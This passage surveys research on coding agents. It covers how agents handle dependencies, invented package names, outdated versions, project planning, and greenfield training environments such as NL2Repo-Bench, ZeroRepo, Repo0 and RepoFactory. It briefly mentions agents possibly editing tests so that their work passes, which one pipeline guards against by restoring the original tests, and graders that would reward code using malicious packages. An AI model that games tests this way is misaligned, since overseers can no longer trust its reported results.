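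Someone still has to make the dependency versions work together, and increasingly another agent does this. *EnvPilot* (2026) describes RepoLaunch, the module that prepares environments for SWE-bench-Live. RepoLaunch picks a starting image from the project's configuration files, then has an agent install the dependencies and check that the tests run. According to *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025), SWE-rebench's developers reported that automated setup succeeded on only 31% of Python repositories. Projects that don't install can't become tasks, so these datasets probably favor projects that are easy to set up.

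Agents may rarely add libraries in everyday work on existing projects either. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025), only 345 of 26,760 pull requests by agents (1.3%) added a dependency. Those 345 averaged about six new dependencies each, largely because a few created whole new projects.

The 1.3% may be too low. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 24,000 additions by agents in the same collection of pull requests, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and Çakar's team covered more languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

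### Training a model to install existing projects

Several benchmarks test whether an agent can get an existing repository running on a bare machine. Kovrigin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this. The model reads information about a Python repository and writes one installation script, without seeing any error messages.

They first fine-tuned it on 2,500 scripts by a larger model that had run without errors. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

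- –1 if the answer contains no script
- 0 if the script ends with an error
- 1 – n/100 otherwise, but never below 0, where n is the number of imports that still don't work

Running every script in its own container would have taken a lot of compute, so another model, GPT-4.1, read each script and predicted the outcome. The table shows how many repositories or tasks each model solved at least once in several attempts.

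| Model | EnvBench (329 repositories, 5 attempts) | Repo2Run (420 repositories, 5 attempts) | Terminal-Bench (80 tasks, 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 25 | 98 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 19 | 77 | 9 |
| Both | 27 | 103 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 106 | 45 |

The 8-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-5 on Repo2Run, which is better evidence of learning than EnvBench because the model had trained on 228 of the EnvBench repositories. Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of multi-step command-line work, and the fully trained model solved half as many tasks there as it had before training. Kovrigin and colleagues conclude that the model got better at using a terminal in general, but their figures don't support this.

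They also studied GPT-4o's scripts for 40 repositories to see what went wrong. For 25% of the repositories, the script omitted packages that the code used but the configuration files didn't list. Conflicting versions caused failures in only 7.5%. Much of the difficulty was therefore finding out what somebody else's code needs. An agent that has just written the program itself should have less trouble with this.

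Reading error messages and trying again probably helps a lot. *EnvAgent* (2026) presents a multi-agent system that plans a project's dependencies, tries to build the environment and repairs it after each failure. It built working environments for an average of 43.5 of 54 repositories (81%), compared with 23.5 (44%) for Codex and Claude Code. Its developers also built the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

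In all these benchmarks, the existing code determines which libraries the agent has to install, so the agent makes the third decision but not the first two.

### Zero2Repo

Zero2Repo comes closer to greenfield work. The agent starts with an empty folder and has two hours to rebuild an open-source project under a disguised name. The September 2026 release has 11 tasks, eight in Python and one each in TypeScript, Go and C++. The projects include Git LFS, which manages large files in Git, and a parser for TOML settings files.

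The agent gets a description of the required behavior and a contract that defines the public functions and commands, with a combined median length of about 19,000 words. It designs the internals and writes the project's packaging and build files. It can't reach code-hosting sites or install the original project.

The paper is less clear about how much the agent has to do about dependencies. Its introduction says that the agent installs them, but the instructions given to the agents say that the libraries the project needs are already available. The agent may use other general-purpose libraries, but most of the choice has already been made.

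The grader tests whether the result is self-contained. It copies the agent's folder into a fresh container without network access and runs the hidden tests, with no installation or build step. Any extra library the agent installed outside that folder will be missing, and any compiled files the task asks for must already be in the folder. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

| Model and harness | Tasks solved | Average time |
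|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 10 of 11 | 14 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 9 of 11 | 20 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 High, Cursor CLI | 7 of 11 | 52 minutes |

None of the seven failures came from a build error or a missing package. Each failed submission passed between 89.9% and 99.4% of its tests, and the remaining tests failed mainly because the program broke a rarely used rule or lacked a working feature. The nearest thing to a setup problem was in Grok's version of Git LFS, which always called a program named `ssh` and ignored the setting for choosing a different one, so the tests of SSH connections ended with "executable file not found." The specification didn't mention that setting.

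In RepoGenesis, by contrast, dependency problems made up 23.8% of failures. The difference could come from newer models, preinstalled libraries or the choice of projects. Zero2Repo uses well-known projects, and on one parser task 71% of Opus's lines were identical to lines in the original. Each model attempted each task only once. The results show that strong agents can package a familiar project when its libraries are already installed, but not that they can choose and install the libraries for a new one.

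### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend a library that doesn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each, then extracted every package name from the install commands and import statements in the answers. Churilov looked each name up in the live registries, using two methods on two days.

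Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model named them. An earlier study that used the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, was at 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up. All five models invented more package names in Python than in JavaScript.

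These rates are easy to overestimate. The Python image library installed as `scikit-image` is imported as `skimage`, so correct code can seem to name a package that doesn't exist. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such imports as inventions, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an automatic classifier that flagged 179 of 823 package names as invented, although half of the flagged names were in the registry.

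An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the agent sees the error. It is more dangerous if an attacker has registered the name and uploaded harmful code under it, a trick known as slopsquatting, because the installation then succeeds. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models.

This has been rare so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously removed malware. Churilov tested models without tools, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would install such a package. But a grader that checks only whether a program installs and passes its tests would give full reward to a program that uses a harmful package,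 as long as the package also worked.

### Outdated and vulnerable versions

Even when the library is real, an agent can pick a poor version. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) has 60 tasks, each based on a popular package but never naming it. One is to build a Python project that does "heavy numerical array and matrix computations," for which an agent might choose NumPy. Two agents attempted each task three times. The table shows how often, in runs where they declared the expected package, they declared a version that excluded the latest release.

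| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated build steps) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Without GitHub Actions, the totals fall to 10% and 22%. The agents did well where a command such as `npm install` fetches the newest version by default. GitHub Actions has no such command, and the agents wrote its version numbers from memory. Knowing which tool to use seems to matter more here than knowing about the packages.

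Sharma and colleagues also built a checker that blocks outdated versions and tells the agent the current one. With the checker, Opus ended up using the latest release in 39 of 42 runs involving outdated versions, and DeepSeek did in 52 of 54.

The latest version isn't always the best one, though, and the agents chose some older versions deliberately, for compatibility. An upgrade can also break a program in ways its tests miss. *Update from Hell* (2026) mentions an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the existing safety checks but failed after deployment.

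Known security flaws are a less debatable measure. Singla and colleagues checked the dependency versions that agents and people added or updated in real pull requests. The chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability at the time in 2.46% of agents' changes and 1.64% of humans'. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Across all changes, agents introduced 924 vulnerabilities and removed 826, while humans introduced 659 and removed 1,975. The researchers caution that the two groups may have worked on different tasks. If people handled more of the security updates, for instance, that would explain some of the gap.

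### Whether agents choose good libraries

No published study appears to measure whether the chosen library suits the project. The work above measures whether packages exist, install, are up to date and are free of known flaws, but a library can meet all these conditions and still be wrong for the project.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment provides some incidental evidence on the first decision, whether to use a library at all. Opus declared no dependency in 34 of 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 JavaScript runs. JavaScript projects often rely on very small packages, so doing without one may have been sensible. The researchers excluded these runs and didn't assess the code Opus wrote instead.

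Two groups plan more direct tests. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a protocol for testing whether written instructions change an agent's choices in five staged projects. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark called DepDec-Bench but have not yet tested any agents on it. They note that developers rarely record the alternatives they considered, and that a choice of library seldom has one right answer.

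Their proposal avoids some of this difficulty by using cases where the answer is fairly clear. In one example, the agent has to fix date parsing in a project that already includes a suitable library. It passes if it uses that library and fails if it adds another or writes its own parser. In another, it has to verify a cryptographic signature, and writing its own code to do so counts as unsafe. They also suggest pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the project already has the library, which would show whether an agent checks what is available before it decides.

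Choosing between P and Q would remain hard to grade. DepDec-Bench would use a list of approved libraries. If the agent sees the list, much of the decision is already made, and if it doesn't, it has to guess what the benchmark's designers approve of. A benchmark could instead set the task several years in the past and score each library by what happened to it afterwards, such as whether its developers kept fixing security flaws. But the model's training data may include later text that shows which libraries survived.

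## Breaking a project into parts and planning the work

After an agent has chosen an architecture and libraries, it still has to divide the project into parts that it can build and check separately, which is called decomposition. It also has to decide the order of the work and have a way to notice when the plan has gone wrong.

### A plan for the booking site

In the better of the tennis club's two designs, four of the six parts call the bookings module, and only that module reads the database, which makes five links in total. The fewer links there are, the less an agent needs to know about the rest of the program while it works on one part.

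The links also determine the order of work. The database comes first, the bookings module second, and the other four can follow in any order. Only 24 of the 720 possible orders satisfy this. An agent that starts with the invoice has to guess what the bookings module will return.

Next, the agent decides what each part guarantees to the others. For example, it has to decide whether `bookings_between(first_day, last_day)` includes bookings on the last day. If the invoice code relies on that day being included but the bookings module leaves it out, every June invoice will omit the games played on June 30, even though each part looks correct by itself.

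| Part | Depends on | A guarantee to settle | A check of this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Nothing | A stored booking comes back unchanged | Save a booking and reload it |
| Bookings module | Database | `bookings_between` includes both days | Book a game on June 30, then ask for June |
| Booking form | Bookings module | A taken court produces a message | Book the same court twice |
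| Calendar | Bookings module | Each game appears from start to end | Supply two made-up bookings |
| Reminder email | Bookings module | Each booking produces one email | Run it twice and count the emails |
| Invoice | Bookings module | The charge depends on the length of the game | Supply a 60-minute and a 90-minute game |

While writing the invoice, the agent finds that the bookings module deletes canceled bookings, which the invoice needs because the club charges for late cancellations. The database now has to keep these bookings and the module has to mark them as canceled, so the calendar and the reminder email have to be changed to skip them. If the agent has kept a list of the links between parts, it can see which finished parts to recheck. Without the list, it may fix the invoice but leave canceled games on the calendar.

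A one-file bug fix needs far less planning. For sympy-22714, the agent had to find the check that raised the error, trigger the crash, change one condition and run the tests. The parts and their guarantees already existed. If the repair failed, the agent could undo it and try another. Even in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, which includes feature requests, the average reference plan has only two steps.

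### What NL2Repo-Bench asks for

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete a whole project. In each of the 104 tasks, the agent must build a Python library, starting with an empty folder and one document, which averages 18,800 tokens. When the agent stops, the grader runs the test suite of the open-source project on which the task is based. The score is the share of tests that pass, averaged over all tasks.

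The documents give the agent most of the original developers' breakdown of the project, which leaves it less to plan. The paper says that agents get no scaffolding or function signatures, but its instructions for writing the documents require a complete directory layout and the name and signature of every class and function. The documents also list the libraries the project needs. The agent still has to decide in what order to work, keep the files consistent with each other and judge when the library is finished.

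In December 2025, the best result was 40.2%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. It passed 51.8% of the tests on projects of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those of 4,000 lines or more. No agent passed every test on more than five of the 104 projects.

Many runs ended before the work was done. In 84.5% of its runs, GPT-5 never declared the task finished, often because it stopped to ask whether to continue and nobody was there to answer. Qwen3-Thinking declared the task finished within 100 turns on 49.0% of tasks. The paper counts every run that short as premature, a crude rule because an agent might complete a small library in 100 turns. Other libraries failed because one file could not import another, or because a function's signature differed from the one the tests expected. The paper doesn't report how many failed for these reasons.

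The developers also found that models that used a task-tracking tool more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.711. They conclude that planning is central to building large repositories. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it comes from nine models and a stronger model may do many useful things more often. GPT-5 made a larger share of its calls to the tool than any other model but scored only 21.7%.

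In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 40.2% to 59.4% when it could see the grading tests while it worked, and the number of projects it passed completely rose from 3 to 18. An agent can use the tests to see which parts are unfinished, so part of what Sonnet 4.5 lacked was a reliable check on its progress. But the tests also fill in details that the document leaves vague, and the experiment can't separate these two benefits.

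### Scores beside SWE-bench Verified

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026), a paper about the RepoFactory system for generating training tasks, lists results for recent models on both NL2Repo-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

A second greenfield benchmark, *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), helps in interpreting them. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. The specifications describe only behavior that a user can observe and leave the internal structure to the agent. The team wrote new tests to match, and a project succeeds only if it passes all of them. They also reran NL2Repo-Bench with one simple harness and no network access, and counted the projects that passed every test.

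| Model | Verified: tasks resolved | NL2Repo-Bench: average share of tests passed | NL2Repo-Bench rerun: projects fully passed | E2E-SWE: projects fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 75.3% | 22.1% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 56.8% | 7.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.8% | 48.9% | – | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 45.1% | – | 46.1% |

The first two columns come from the RepoFactory paper. It names Claude Code 2.1.140 as its harness but doesn't say whether its team ran the closed models or copied published scores. Gaps in its table suggest that at least some scores came from elsewhere. Opus 5's Verified score is close to the one on Vals AI's leaderboard.

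A difference in harness probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% on NL2Repo-Bench in three harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that Opus 5 passed between 34 and 37 of 45 tasks in every Claude Code setup tested, including a year-old version. Network access may matter more, because the original NL2Repo-Bench setup didn't restrict the agents' tools, which included a web browser. An agent could have looked up the library it was supposed to rebuild.

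The two benchmarks are also scored differently. SWE-bench Verified counts only fully solved tasks, while NL2Repo-Bench averages the share of tests passed. In a typical SWE-bench task, 51 of the 52 grading tests already pass at the start, so an agent that changed nothing would score 98% under NL2Repo-Bench's method. If NL2Repo-Bench counted only fully solved tasks, Opus 5's score on it would be closer to 22% than to 75%.

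Neither figure measures planning alone. A library has many more behaviors to get right than a bug fix, and its original tests may check details that a correct new version doesn't have to share. Memorization may also raise both scores, since models have probably seen many of the NL2Repo-Bench libraries too.

Opus 5 fully passed three times as large a share of projects on E2E-SWE as on NL2Repo-Bench, even though it had to design the structure itself. The original E2E-SWE projects also tend to be larger, with a median of about 7,400 lines, whereas most NL2Repo-Bench projects have fewer than 4,000. E2E-SWE's short test suites, with a median of 38 tests, make a perfect result easier, but the comparison still suggests that having to divide the work themselves is not the main reason the strongest models fail at large projects.

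NL2Repo-Bench may soon no longer distinguish between the best models. In Lyu, Yin and Zhang's *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 94.4% on ten randomly chosen tasks, with one run per task.

### The Repository Planning Graph

Most agents write their plans in ordinary prose, if they write them down at all. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, put the plan into a data structure instead. Their Repository Planning Graph is a tree of features in which the main branches also stand for folders, the smaller ones for files and the leaves for functions or classes. Extra links record which data passes from one part to another. A system called ZeroRepo builds the graph and then writes the code. For a machine-learning library, it works like this:

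1. The model collects features over 30 rounds. It searches a catalog of 1.5 million software features, partly for close matches to the request and partly in branches it hasn't explored yet.
2. It groups the features into modules with few links between them. A formula for judging clusters, for example, moves from the clustering module to one for evaluation.
3. It assigns a folder to each module and a file to each group of related features.
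4. It adds the data flows. Data loading feeds the algorithms, and the algorithms feed the evaluation module, which determines the order of the work.
5. It defines interfaces that several parts share, such as a common base class for all the algorithms, and turns each remaining feature into a function or class.
6. ZeroRepo goes through the graph in dependency order. For each function, the model writes tests and then code, with up to eight rounds of debugging. Only code that passes its tests enters the repository, and further tests check that the modules work together.

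Luo and colleagues tested the system on RepoCraft, where agents rebuild six well-known Python projects, including Django and pandas, from short descriptions under disguised names. Coverage is the share of the original's feature categories that the new version includes. To measure correctness, a model looks for the function that matches each of 1,052 test cases and adapts the original test to call it, so agents can choose their own function names. The procedure is imperfect, since the original projects pass only 81.0% of the tests.

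| System | Model | Coverage | Tests passed | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 292 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 10,587 |
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 36,941 |

The paper emphasizes ZeroRepo's gains over Claude Code, 27.3 points in coverage and 35.8 in tests passed, but the two systems used different models. ZeroRepo and OpenHands both ran on o3-mini, and ZeroRepo's lead there is even larger. However, OpenHands stopped before writing 300 lines on projects that average about 98,000, so its score is little evidence of how well it plans.

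ZeroRepo also adds a feature catalog, a fixed testing routine and many rounds of repair, any of which could raise the score even if the plan were no better. The catalog was not essential. On the machine-learning project, ZeroRepo without the catalog covered 87.2% of the feature categories after 30 rounds and 97.9% after 40, compared with 59.6% for Claude Code.

### How Repo0 revises a plan

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) object in *Repo0* that a first plan is rarely right and that ZeroRepo treats its graph as a fixed blueprint. Their system, Repo0, revises the division into parts before any code exists. It keeps one graph that links requirements that belong together and another that links components by their dependencies. It also lists which components serve which requirements.

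A language model writes the first version of both graphs. A program then looks for components with too many unrelated duties, using a measure called cohesion. For a component that serves k requirements, where k is at least 2,

cohesion = (links among its requirements) / (k(k − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of possible pairs. Suppose one component of the booking site handles making a booking, canceling it, calculating the invoice and producing the PDF. Making a booking is linked to canceling it, canceling is linked to calculating the invoice (because of the late fee), and calculating the invoice is linked to producing the PDF. That is three links out of six possible pairs, so cohesion is 0.5. Repo0 splits a component when its cohesion is below 2/3 and it serves more than a certain number of requirements. Here it would split the component at its weakest point, the late-fee link, to produce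 a bookings component and an invoice component, each with a cohesion of 1.

The program also looks for components that do the same job:

coupling(A, B) = (requirements that both serve) / (requirements that either serves)

If component A handles creation, cancellation and clash checks, and component B handles all of these plus the calendar, their coupling is 3/4. Two components become a candidate for merging if their coupling is above 0.7 and more than one link connects their requirements. The model then decides whether to merge them. Repo0 repeats these steps until nothing qualifies for a split or a merge. It then writes the code in dependency order, with tests for each component.

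Programmers normally use "coupling" to mean how much one part depends on another, but this formula measures only how much the parts' duties overlap. It would not detect the problem in the worse of the club's two designs, where several parts with different duties read the database directly.

Chen and colleagues compared Repo0 with ZeroRepo and with mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent. They rewrote RepoCraft's descriptions to remove hints about structure. Each system planned the repository in its own way, but all then used the same procedure to write, test and repair the code. This makes the comparison a better test of planning than the original RepoCraft comparison. The table shows the share of tests passed.

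| Project | Model | mini-SWE-agent | ZeroRepo | Repo0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| requests | GPT-5 mini | 4.1% | 31.5% | 51.0% |
| statsmodels | GPT-5 mini | 0.0% | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| django | GPT-5 mini | 37.0% | 47.3% | 74.4% |
| requests | DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.9% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| statsmodels | DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.7% | 39.3% | 69.0% |
| django | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 46.5% | 74.1% |

Both planning systems beat the simple agent every time, and Repo0 beat ZeroRepo by between 8 and 30 points. Repo0's developers ran all the systems themselves, using models much weaker than the best of 2026.

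The researchers also tested Repo0 with one feature removed at a time. Without splitting and merging, the pass rate fell by 8 to 13 points. Without dependency order, it fell by 30 points on statsmodels, by 7 on Django and not at all on requests, a much smaller project. The effect of removing splitting and merging is uncertain because the paper gives two pass rates for statsmodels without them, 73.5% and 81.9%. The higher figure would reduce the loss from 12 points to less than 4.

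### Missing skill or losing track

If a model does better when given a plan, it may be bad at dividing up a project, or it may do this well when asked but lose track of its own plan over hundreds of steps. Practice at planning should help with the first problem, while better notes or shorter sessions might solve the second without any training.

ZeroRepo's results suggest that models have at least some planning skill. The same o3-mini that wrote 292 lines in OpenHands made the planning decisions in ZeroRepo. The surrounding program gave it each decision in turn and stored the answers.

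Repo0's results suggest that some skill is missing too. Chen and colleagues let GPT-5 mini decide which components to split and merge on statsmodels, with a limit of one, three or five rounds. The results got worse after the first round because the model kept dividing components that were already small enough. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, since the current plan was part of the input. But the test covered only one model on one project, and allowing five rounds may have encouraged the model to keep making changes.

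The most direct evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who studied agents that can delegate parts of a project to *subagents*, separate agents working in parallel. To delegate, an agent has to break the project into parts. On randomly chosen tasks from NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench, delegating raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost up to 3.8 times as much.

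The gains were larger on hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues investigated why. In a ProgramBench task that rebuilds a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. It passed 75% alone after they added one instruction to try out the original program's whole interface first and check every recorded behavior before finishing. The model could do nearly all of this work alone, but had stopped checking too soon. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

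Another experiment tested whether agents lose track of their work in a long conversation. On three hard tasks, the researchers took a single agent's unfinished code and either let the agent continue in the same conversation or passed the code to a series of new sessions with empty conversations. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks with both models tested. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol also finished with a clearly higher score when using new sessions. Since the model and the starting code were the same, the long conversation itself must have been slowing the agent down.

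Subagents also produced more files and shorter functions than the single agent. They scored clearly higher on the task where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. Where it had written separate modules, they scored only slightly higher or fell behind. This fits the idea that poor decomposition lowers scores, but the researchers only observed the difference in structure and didn't vary it.

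A cleaner experiment would vary both the plan and how often the agent sees it. Some agents would write their own plan, and others would get one from experienced developers. Half of each group would see the plan only at the start, and the other half would see the relevant part again before each step. All the agents would have the same budget and would have to keep working until it ran out, so that stopping early couldn't affect the result. Invented scores show how to read the outcome:

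| | Plan shown once | Plan shown before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 40% | 55% |
| Developers' plan | 45% | 60% |

Here, repeating the plan adds 15 points and improving it adds 5, so the agents' main problem would be losing track of the plan. If the gains were reversed, the main problem would be a lack of planning skill.

NL2Repo-Bench already gives agents something like the developers' plan. Removing the layout and interfaces from half of its documents would show how much agents depend on them. The graders would then need either tests that don't rely on internal names, as in E2E-SWE, or a way to adapt the tests to each agent's code, as in RepoCraft.

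## What current training environments leave to the agent and what they reward

NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench only test agents. Since late 2025, researchers have also published sets of tasks for training agents to write whole projects. Five such sets differ greatly in how much they leave to the agent. None of them rewards one working architecture over another or lets the agent ask anyone what to build.

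### Building the greenfield environments

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) presents SWE-Playground, a pipeline that needs no existing code. A language model invents a project, such as a parser or a compiler, with exact input and output formats. It divides the project into at most five phases, the phases into modules, and the modules into tasks about the size of one pull request. For each task, it writes a checklist of things to test. An agent then creates the files, lists the dependencies and adds *stubs* (functions with a name and arguments but no working code). Another agent writes strict tests for the next task.

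The agent that produces the training data starts work only after this, filling in the stubs until the tests pass. It may read the tests only after writing some checks of its own, and the pipeline restores the original tests before scoring in case the agent has edited them. Once a project works, the pipeline can also insert a bug and have an agent fix it or write a test that reproduces it, or empty the finished functions and have an agent rewrite the library.

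The other four sets start from real projects. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,818 tasks in which the agent gets documentation and writes the repository it describes. One agent lists what the original project can do, and each capability becomes a chapter of the documentation. A program runs the project's unit tests and records which functions they use. The documentation gives import paths and expected behavior for the functions the tests call directly, and also covers internal functions that affect the results. It leaves out the remaining internal functions, so the agent can replace them as it likes. The agent's workspace keeps the original build configuration and libraries but not the code, the tests or the Git history.

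RepoFactory, the system behind *From Repositories to Training Environments*, has produced 10,159 tasks from Python projects in a similar way. The agent gets a specification and an API manifest, which lists the public functions and classes it must write. A program checks both documents for every name the original tests import and sends them back for revision if a name is missing. The libraries are already installed, and the agent has no network access.

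*MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) and *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) use ProgramBench's format, in which the agent gets documentation and a program that it can run but not read. *MindForge* started with 2,235 repositories of command-line tools and collected 1,001 trajectories on 562 of them, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. *ProgramGym* built 1,648 tasks from programs in C, C++, Go and Rust, with hidden tests that agents write in several rounds. After each round, the pipeline gives them a list of untested functions and flags tests that fail on the original program, give different results when repeated, accept a dummy program or check too little.

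### What each environment leaves open

The table labels decisions in these environments as *given*, *exercised* or *rewarded*. A decision counts as rewarded only if the score depends on its direct result. Planning, for example, counts as exercised because a good plan makes success more likely, but an agent that reaches the same program without a plan gets the same score. In fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories, the rule for keeping a trajectory takes the place of the reward. Where a decision is marked "partly given" or "mostly given," the rest is exercised.

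| Environment | Localization | Reproduction | Requirements | Architecture | Interfaces | Dependencies | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical issue-fix set | Rewarded | Exercised | Mostly given | Given | Given | Given | Barely exercised |
| SWE-Playground | Rewarded | Rewarded | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given |
| DeNovoSWE | Exercised | Exercised | Given | Partly given | Mostly given | Given | Partly given |
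| RepoFactory | Exercised | Exercised | Given | Partly given | Mostly given | Given | Partly given |
| MindForge | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised (build rewarded) | Exercised |
| ProgramGym | Exercised | Exercised | Rewarded | Exercised | Exercised | Given (build rewarded) | Exercised |

The first two columns show that greenfield tasks also give practice at bug-fixing, because an agent that writes thousands of lines will make mistakes and have to find them. In MindForge, 736 of the 1,001 trajectories contain a visible failure, and in 81% of those the teacher tried to locate the fault. In RepoFactory's training data, 78% of trajectories include checks with assertions or file comparisons, and 33% run a test suite. The table uses the label "exercised" because an agent can rewrite the faulty part without searching for the fault.

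SWE-Playground builds projects from scratch, but its row is almost the same as the issue-fix row because its pipeline does the design work and the agent that produces the training data receives the finished design. The prompt for inventing projects also forbids high-level libraries for the core of the work, so the agent doesn't decide whether to write that code or use someone else's. Zhu and colleagues could in principle train on the planning steps as well, but they would need a way to grade plans, because their tests check code written within one plan and don't compare different plans.

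SWE-Playground has the agent add to the same project task by task, which could teach it how poor structure makes later tasks harder. But Zhu and colleagues designed the pipeline to write each new set of tests to fit the existing code, so that the agent would not have to revise it.

The tests in DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory import functions by name, which determines the interface and some of the architecture. If a test imports `overlaps` from `club.slots`, the agent must create a module called `slots` in a package called `club`. Suppose RepoFactory made a task from the better of the tennis club's two programs, in which only the bookings module reads the database. If the tests import `bookings_between`, the manifest has to list it, so the agent gets the function that made this design better without having to think of it. The agent could still write invoice code that reads the database directly,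 and the tests would pass.

Yang and colleagues argue that a requirements document leaves the agent no requirements to discover and no architecture to design. They are right about the requirements in DeNovoSWE and RepoFactory, but their claim about architecture is too strong, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave the purely internal functions unspecified.

MindForge leaves almost every design decision to the teacher, but almost none of these decisions affect which trajectories the student learns from. It keeps a trajectory if the teacher declared the work finished and the build script produces a program. It doesn't filter by tests, on the grounds that there is no clear threshold for success. MindForge reports some design activity in 87.1% of the trajectories, but that figure comes from a rule-based parser that looks for signs of each activity, so it doesn't measure whether the designs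 were good. If the teacher tends to put the whole program in one file, the student can learn to do the same.

Yang and colleagues criticize MindForge for counting incorrect programs as successes. This may do less harm than it seems, because SERA found that checking the final patch made little difference to what a student model learned. However, that experiment was on issue-fixing, and nobody appears to have repeated it for whole programs.

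ProgramGym's hidden tests reward working out the requirements. An agent that never discovers one of the original program's options will fail the tests for it. The agent can choose any compiled language and internal structure, but the tests check only the program's behavior. ProgramGym also comes with its own harness, Program-Agent, which makes some of the planning decisions for the agent, such as when to stop exploring and start writing code. It starts with a session that only investigates the original program, then alternates between sessions that write code and sessions that compare the new program with the original.

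In SWE-Playground, DeNovoSWE, RepoFactory and ProgramGym, the libraries are in place before the agent starts, so the agent gets almost no practice in comparing them. None of the environments in the table has a client who comes back later with a request, such as 90-minute games, that the first design makes hard to meet. Some datasets, such as the shortened SWE-Gym issues, are meant for training agents to ask questions, but those questions are about changes to existing code.

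### How RepoFactory rates a task

RepoFactory has a formula that measures structure, but it applies the formula to the task and not to the agent's work. The score is

Q = A · C · S

A is 1 if the original project gets full marks from the tests and an untouched workspace gets zero. Otherwise A is 0, and so is Q.

C measures how interconnected the original program is. If it has N functions, and R is the number of pairs in which the first function can reach the second through some chain of calls, then

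C = R / N²

Each function also counts as reaching itself. S measures the amount of work, from the number of lines of code and the number D of libraries the project uses directly:

S = log₁₀(lines) + log₁₀(1 + D) – 2

A valid task scores about 0.079 if its original project has 4,200 lines (the median in RepoFactory), 9 libraries, 100 functions and 300 reachable pairs. Here C = 300/10,000 = 0.03 and S = log₁₀ 4,200 − log₁₀ 10 ≈ 3.62 − 1 = 2.62, so the score is 1 × 0.03 × 2.62 ≈ 0.079. The table shows how the score changes with the project.

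| Original project | C | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 lines, 9 libraries, 100 functions, 300 pairs | 0.030 | 2.62 | 0.079 |
| The same with 19 libraries | 0.030 | 2.92 | 0.088 |
| The same with 600 pairs | 0.060 | 2.62 | 0.157 |
| Twice the lines, functions and pairs | 0.015 | 2.92 | 0.044 |

Raising the number of libraries from 9 to 19 adds as much to S as doubling the code, even though the agent doesn't choose or install any of them. In the last row, doubling the project while each function reaches as many others as before lowers Q, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of N. A construction agent has up to 12 rounds to revise the original code, the specification and the tests, and it picks either C or S to improve in each round. The pipeline keeps a valid revision if the chosen measure rises, even if Q falls, so the effect on Q matters less in practice.

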